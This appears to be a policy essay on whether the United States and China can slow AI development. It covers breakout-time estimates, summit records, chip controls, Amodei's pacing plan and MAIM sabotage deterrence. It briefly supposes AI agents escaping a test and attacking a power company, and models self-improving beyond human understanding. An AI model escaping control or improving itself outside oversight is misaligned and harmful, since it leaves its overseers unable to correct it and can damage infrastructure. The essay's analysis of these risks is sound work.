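| Change to Gan's example | How long both sides gain from the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
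| Both do matching safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

All of these are well short of the five-year pause in Plan A. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact dates mean little, but the direction is hard to dispute. Countries that start with a smaller gap between them also have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

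Negotiators can limit the growth in compute. MIRI's draft allows the executive council to cap the yearly production of AI chips, so that new chips mostly replace old ones, and requires the council's consent for sales of chipmaking equipment. MIRI also considered a stricter plan in which countries would dismantle their chips and factories. A government might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI, and MIRI thinks good monitoring makes that unnecessary.

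A production cap would lengthen the breakout time more reliably than better sensors. It would also preserve much of Nvidia's advantage over Huawei. That should reassure Americans who fear China would catch up during a pause, but it would give Beijing a reason to refuse.

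## Are Washington and Beijing willing to agree on limits?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, but neither has publicly offered to limit how capable its AI becomes. They are not close to agreeing on a pause. Whether they could eventually agree depends largely on how much each government fears losing control of AI and which country it thinks is winning.

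### The record from Lima to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about export controls, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That month a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. Neither gave up much, since neither country was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision.

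When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's CISS in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They signed nothing during the visit (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in New York (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

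Xi's state visit later that week produced the most detailed official texts so far. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists, as its seventh item, an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents.

A White House fact sheet has almost the same text, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to be cautious about agreements that only one side has announced.

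Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) adds that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other. Nobody has published detailed terms for the AI channel, which some people have compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The memorandum that the superpowers signed in 1963 to set up that hotline even specified the route of the cable.

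The American government soon played down what it had agreed to. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). About a week after the summit, The Star reported that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and had announced the voluntary White House Accord with American companies (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He may have been rejecting a joint project rather than all cooperation, since he didn't cancel the dialogue.

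Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke of joint guardrails, or "minimum guardrails" in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

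The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. In it, Xi calls for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. China may not have rejected Bessent's version, but it can easily disown a promise that only the United States has announced.

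| Meeting | Both sides reported | Only the American side reported | Only the Chinese side reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | | |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | A shared term, "super intelligence" | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific commitment on AI | Guardrails, and human involvement in military decisions | Xi's call for coordination on AI safety risks |

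### What the agreements leave out

None of these agreements caps capabilities, requires inspections or imposes a pause. Either country could comply with all of them and still cross the self-improvement threshold next month. Even the military agreement, if China confirms it, would only keep a person involved in major operations. It wouldn't limit the AI that advises that person or helps design the weapons.

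An incident channel could still prevent a war. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call from Washington could help correct that. Real limits can also follow soon after such a channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial nuclear test ban that August. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

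### Why Beijing might refuse

A freeze at today's level would keep China in second place, and China would probably still face export controls. The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. At their September summit, Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026)). Xi seems to have been asking for the controls to be relaxed as part of any serious cooperation.

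Chinese commentators also doubted American motives before the summit. According to Asia Times, they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. They expected the US to tighten its controls regardless, and thought this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. People who believe this have little reason to accept a limit now, because they expect China's position to improve.

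China has rejected arms control before when it was the weaker side. When the first Trump administration pressed it to join nuclear talks with Russia, Beijing replied that the United States and Russia should first cut their own, far larger arsenals. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan in both of this autumn's meetings, so a dispute over the island could end an AI agreement even if both sides were complying with it.

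Beijing would probably also resist foreign inspectors at Huawei's factories and at data centers that the Chinese military might use.

### Why Washington might refuse

The United States would have to give up part of a lead that its leaders think is large and valuable. Bessent said in November that American companies' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also thought that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. An official who believes both will see little reason to give up the lead in return for a promise from China.

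Trump also dislikes international rules in general. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit. He could still make a deal directly with Xi, which is the kind of diplomacy he seems to prefer. But a verified pause would need a permanent body of inspectors, and his officials would probably call that global governance.

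American law also makes a lasting agreement difficult. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can drop it. Chinese negotiators remember that Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and they might reasonably ask whether an American promise would outlast his term.

### Why each might agree

Fear of losing control of AI is the reason for limits that the two governments could most easily share. Xi brought up human control in September and November, and Chinese regulators now treat self-improving AI as a real danger. This worry hasn't yet made Beijing willing to slow down, but Chinese officials who want limits can now quote Xi on human control.

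Domestic pressure for a slowdown is stronger in the United States than in China. Tech workers, company chiefs and some members of Congress have called for one in the United States, while the rising worry in China is about jobs.

Both governments also want to keep dangerous AI abilities away from criminals. Xi proposed that they "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and Bessent complains about cyberattacks that use Chinese models. A shared limit on the hacking ability of open-weight models would protect both countries, though it would hardly delay superintelligence. Moonshot has already accepted such a limit voluntarily.

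A deal also has to leave both sides better off than racing. The earlier illustration can show when that is possible. Suppose each country values its own victory at 1, its rival's at 0.3 and a tie at 0.6, and the risk of catastrophe is still 30 percent in a race and 10 percent in a mutual slowdown.

| What happens | Worth to China | Worth to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A race that China has a 10 percent chance of winning | 0.26 | 0.65 |
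| A race that China has a 50 percent chance of winning | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| A slowdown that keeps China's chance at 10 percent | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| A slowdown that ends in a tie | 0.54 | 0.54 |

If both governments think China has a 10 percent chance of winning the AI race, both should prefer slowing down to racing, even if that keeps China behind. If both think they are evenly matched, both should prefer a tie. But if each is optimistic about itself, with Americans putting China's chance at 10 percent and the Chinese putting it at 50 percent, China rejects a slowdown that keeps it behind and the United States rejects a tie.

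A compromise could still work even though the two countries disagree about who is ahead. On these numbers, both would be better off with a slowdown that left China with a chance of winning between about 29 and 40 percent than with a race. Negotiators might reach that range by letting China catch up partway or by relaxing some chip controls.

The room for compromise depends on how dangerous the race is. If racing carried only a 10 percent risk and a slowdown halved it, China would demand at least a 45 percent chance of winning and the United States would concede at most 17 percent, so no deal would be possible. Better evidence that AI can escape control could therefore do more to bring about an agreement than another summit.

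### Has geopolitics already ruled out a pause?

In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, security researcher Muhammad Amir argues that rivalry is "quietly dismantling" even a conditional, verified pause. He notes that within a year of tighter American chip controls, Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip that the controls were meant to prevent. This is good evidence that American pressure won't make China stop, but weaker evidence against a pause that China helps design, because China never agreed to the chip controls.

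Another of his examples supports the opposite conclusion. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Amir stresses that rival systems could already reproduce the flaw that had alarmed the government. But the episode also shows that Washington can quickly take a frontier model away from its users when it is worried enough. Washington could not stop a training run in China the same way, but Beijing has at least as much power over Chinese companies as Washington has over American ones.

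Amir's own proposals have done better, since the incident channel and Bessent's military agreement both resemble the narrower limits he prefers to a pause. He hopes that keeping such promises would build a thin record of trust that could lead to deeper cooperation.

People who are more hopeful can point to the dialogue on AI risks that both governments had announced by September 26, 12 days after the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering. But the leaders had already agreed on a dialogue in May, and in July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans to hold talks before Xi's visit. The debate that changed within weeks was mostly the one in the United States, where the heads of rival companies endorsed pacing. Trump also went from agreeing to a dialogue to rejecting calls for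 cooperation within days. A government that changes its position that fast might join or leave a pause unexpectedly.

Expert opinion ranges from cautious approval of the talks to serious doubt about a slowdown. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September summit was important, even without a breakthrough, because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Researchers at Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising" after the May summit. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) warned that slowing companies and countries could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

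Experts also differ over which danger to address first. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed the promises of company leaders alongside the risk to the human race. In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi, Kyle Chan and Thomas Wright discussed whether existential fears are overshadowing immediate threats. Diplomats would probably find it easier to start with immediate threats, because both countries already suffer from hacking and neither has to believe in superintelligence to act. But an agreement limited to those threats would not answer the objection that a pause would hand China the lead.

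Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any limits would have to come from the two leaders. A published definition of an AI incident would be modest progress. A promise about military AI that both governments included in their accounts of the meeting would be better, and a shared limit on any AI capability would be the first of its kind.

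## How much can the United States slow down without an agreement?

Without an agreement, the United States could probably take a few months longer to reach the self-improvement threshold and still get there before China. If it also managed to slow China down, it might gain a year or more. How much that time would help depends on how long it takes to make superintelligence safe, and estimates from people who work on the problem differ by many years.

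### How a country spends its lead

Suppose the leading country is 12 months of work away from the threshold and its rival is 18 months away. At full speed, the leader arrives six months before the rival. At 70 percent of that speed, it arrives after about 17 months, which gives its safety researchers five extra months. Its remaining lead depends on the rival's pace.

| Rival's pace, compared with the leader's old pace | Rival arrives after | Lead left |
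|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 18 months | 0.9 months |
| 90 percent | 20 months | 2.9 months |
| 70 percent | 25.7 months | 8.6 months |

These numbers are illustrative. In the last row, the leader slows down and still ends up further ahead than it began, because its rival has slowed too. This is why people who want the United States to use its lead to slow down also tend to want measures that slow China down.

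*Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) calls the strategy "burning the lead". In Alexander's version, the companies that take the danger seriously stop together for as long as they are jointly ahead of the nearest company that doesn't. They stop at the last possible moment so they can study alignment using models on the brink of superintelligence. He admits that this is dangerous and offers it as a fallback in case a global pause fails. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", a strategy he opposes because its supporters have no plan for what happens if everyone else keeps racing.

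If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down but Meta did not, they could give up only their lead over Meta before falling behind, and that lead could be much shorter than the US lead over China. A federal law would bind all three companies, so the limit would be the US lead over China.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, and most of his plan is about how to verify and enforce such a slowdown. He starts with evaluators embedded in AI companies, who would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

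Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. That was a fair criticism of the September plan, which relied on a voluntary promise, but Amodei's November proposal partly addresses it. The law he now wants would require evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

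Coordination among companies is harder. Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the companies have not agreed on what pacing means. It could mean limiting capabilities, compute, or the share of a company's resources spent on new models rather than on serving existing ones. Someone also has to check compliance, and the government has to remove the legal obstacles to such a deal between competitors. Leicht thinks that if a single major developer refused to join, almost as much risk would remain as before. He also mentions the argument that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

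The most specific part of the plan is the 60 to 90 day wait before a new model may help build the next. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei is trying to draw a line within a wide range of ways to use models in AI development. AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data, and almost nobody worries about that. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds the next, without any human understanding the process. A wait gives people two or three months to study each model before it helps shape another.

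Amodei supports both safety talks with China and continued pressure on it. His first essay urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad.

### What Anthropic has done alone

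Anthropic's own steps are much smaller than the ones it wants Congress to require. Its experimental wait lasts 14 days and applies to each model that "advances the frontier". In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

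Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial in Anthropic's competition with OpenAI, but it matters very little in the race with China, since in the AI Futures Project's model it delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days. But the model measures only speed. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may have done more to protect the American lead than to shorten it.

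The steps also show how far a company will go by itself. Karpf complained in September that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic sold them in November, less than two weeks before the second essay. A listed company can still slow down, but its shareholders will ask why it is doing so when its competitors haven't.

### Domestic rules first, and Plan B

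*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August, goes much further. It suggests that the United States may do better in practice to begin with domestic rules, such as caps on the compute that companies use for research, and then try to extend them to other countries. Such rules would slow China too, since its companies would have less to copy. *AI 2040*, the group's scenario for a slowdown that the United States and China carry out together, puts the international deal before any serious American regulation. The group calls the August proposals tentative and wrote them in about a week.

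Plan B is the group's name for the fallback Lifland describes, in which talks have failed and the United States develops AI as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Timewell's *What Is AI 2040?* gives the plan's blunter name, "Fight China", and describes it as sabotaging the Chinese program while using the American lead to work on safety. Under Plan C, the leading company uses part of its lead for safety, but there is no effort to slow China.

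Amodei's plan and Plan B allow the same amount of slowing down, but Lifland doesn't expect either to make AI safe, because he thinks the safety work needs many more years than the lead provides. He calls the companies' plans to speed up that work with AI "nebulous". If the research needed six years and the lead allowed one, the United States would have five years of work left when it had to choose between falling behind and continuing to develop AI before the research was done.

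Lifland and Amodei also differ over what the government should measure. Amodei would block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers caps on research compute. Officials can count chips, but the science of assessing risk is so immature that every decision to block a model would be open to dispute. A cap is cruder, though, and would slow even companies that had done their safety work well.

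### Making the lead longer

Amodei supports three bills on chips, according to Mowshowitz, who backs them too. As introduced, the MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict the same chipmaking machines that American companies may not sell to China. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to confirm the location of exported chips.

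Anthropic has made this case for some time. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company before a Senate committee, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chinese executives have complained about limits on this access. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

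In 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business, expected tighter controls to widen the gap "in the short term". But controls also give Huawei a guaranteed market at home, so they help the United States most if it slows down in the next two or three years, and much less if the slowdown lasts into the 2030s.

Anthropic estimates that the American lead could grow to 12 to 24 months if Washington closes the loopholes in chip exports and cloud access and cracks down on distillation, The Decoder reports. The company would profit from these policies, but the estimate isn't absurd. Astral Codex Ten separately estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. China's measured lag is only about five months, and copying may explain much of the difference. If China could manage half the old American pace, a lead of 12 to 24 months would let the United States halt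 completely for two to four years before China caught up, compared with one year for a six-month lead. Washington has already closed one of the loopholes with its November rule on renting chips abroad, so if Anthropic is right, China's lag should grow noticeably in 2027.

Limits on distillation would probably add a few months to the US lead, but only once. They also strain diplomacy less than chip controls do, provided companies adopt them on their own. Beijing can hardly call it hostile for Anthropic to make Claude's reasoning harder to extract, though it would object to sanctions on DeepSeek or Moonshot.

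Better security mainly preserves the existing lead rather than lengthening it. Suppose that during a one-year slowdown there is a 30 percent chance that spies steal the best American model and wipe out a six-month lead. The expected lead is then 4.2 months, ignoring other effects. Cutting the chance of theft to 10 percent raises the expected lead to 5.4 months. These odds are invented, but Parrack warns that American companies are not on course to withstand a state's hackers and would probably need the government's help. Security also does the least harm to a later agreement, since both countries would want to keep stolen models away from criminals and from states that hadn't signed.

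Parrack also proposes that the United States use its advantage in chips instead of its lead in time. He estimates that it has about nine times as much compute as China. Counting China's compute as one unit, if China put half of it into research and one American project matched that, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each matched China, the ratio would still be 15 to 1. The United States could therefore do as much research as China, or twice as much, and still devote a great deal of compute to safety, security and defence. This works only if American companies agree not to use most of their chips to race one another, which would probably require a law.

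### How a longer lead could spoil a deal

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's first essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Every new control makes this view more convincing in Beijing and weakens the Chinese officials who want to cooperate.

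A very large lead could also provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people. An attack on Taiwan would be especially damaging because Nvidia's chips come from there, and without them the United States could lose its advantage in compute.

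The opposite view is that pressure produces agreements. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. On this view, the United States should bargain with chip controls. But the threat gives China a reason to agree only if agreeing would end it, and Amodei's plan asks China to slow down and accept the controls as well. The United States can use a control to lengthen its lead or trade it for Chinese restraint, and its leaders would have to be ready to switch from one to the other.

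### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to restrain China in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it. If both sides know this, neither has much reason to race to build superintelligence. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

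*Superintelligence Strategy* describes threats that would escalate. A state might begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. It could also openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or the power stations that supply them and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. To keep this from turning into a general war, the paper recommends that governments make clear how they would respond to particular actions and build data centers far from cities. It also opposes a crash American project to build superintelligence, because China would notice it and respond.

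If such a threat worked, the United States could slow down without relying on China's goodwill, because China's leaders would know that an attempt to race ahead would fail. Even imperfect sabotage would help, because an attack that stopped all Chinese progress for three months would let an American pause last three months longer.

The most common criticism of MAIM is that neither side can tell when to act. A data center looks much the same from outside whether its models are serving customers or redesigning themselves. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. A government could attack too late, or start a conflict over a false alarm. Defenders can reply that big AI companies have many employees whom spies can recruit, and that nuclear deterrence also worked with vague red lines, although nuclear rivals could at least see a missile launch.

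Sabotage is also a much weaker punishment than nuclear retaliation. A state that loses a training run still has its researchers, its algorithms and probably a backup copy of its models, so it may try again somewhere better hidden. Bombing would do more lasting damage, but few governments would bomb a nuclear power without clear evidence of what its AI was doing, and that evidence is hard to get.

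Plan B would be less stable than MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want a threat that holds back both countries. Under Plan B, the United States would sabotage China's program while continuing toward superintelligence itself, and China would have strong reason to sabotage the American program in return. Kokotajlo and colleagues include a version of MAIM's mutual threat, which they call "mutually assured compute destruction", in their preferred plan, but there it backs up a treaty with inspections, so each government would know much more about what the other was doing.

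### Does the middle course answer the China objection?

A 60 to 90 day wait would shorten the American lead by about two months at most, and better security or tighter controls might win that time back. This counters the claim that any slowdown would hand China the lead. An American official who opposes even a wait this short has to argue that the lead is much shorter than the evidence suggests, or that it is worth more than anything researchers could learn during the wait.

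But the middle course concedes the objection to a longer pause. Under Amodei's rule, how careful American companies can be depends on China's speed. If the lead turns out to be two months, they can slow down by no more than two months, even if their models behave badly in tests. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the claim that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

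His promise to stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely is the exception to the rule, and is hard to reconcile with it. The evidence for that belief would most likely arrive near the threshold, when most of the lead might be gone and stopping would have the greatest downside. He hasn't explained who would judge the evidence or whether Anthropic would stop if OpenAI and DeepSeek did not. Lifland does say that Plan B would continue as slowly as possible at that point.

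The time could help diplomats more than researchers. Singer thinks Beijing may stop refusing to slow down once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. An American slowdown would let those models get closer to the American ones, and give Chinese leaders a chance to see the danger for themselves, before either country crossed the threshold.
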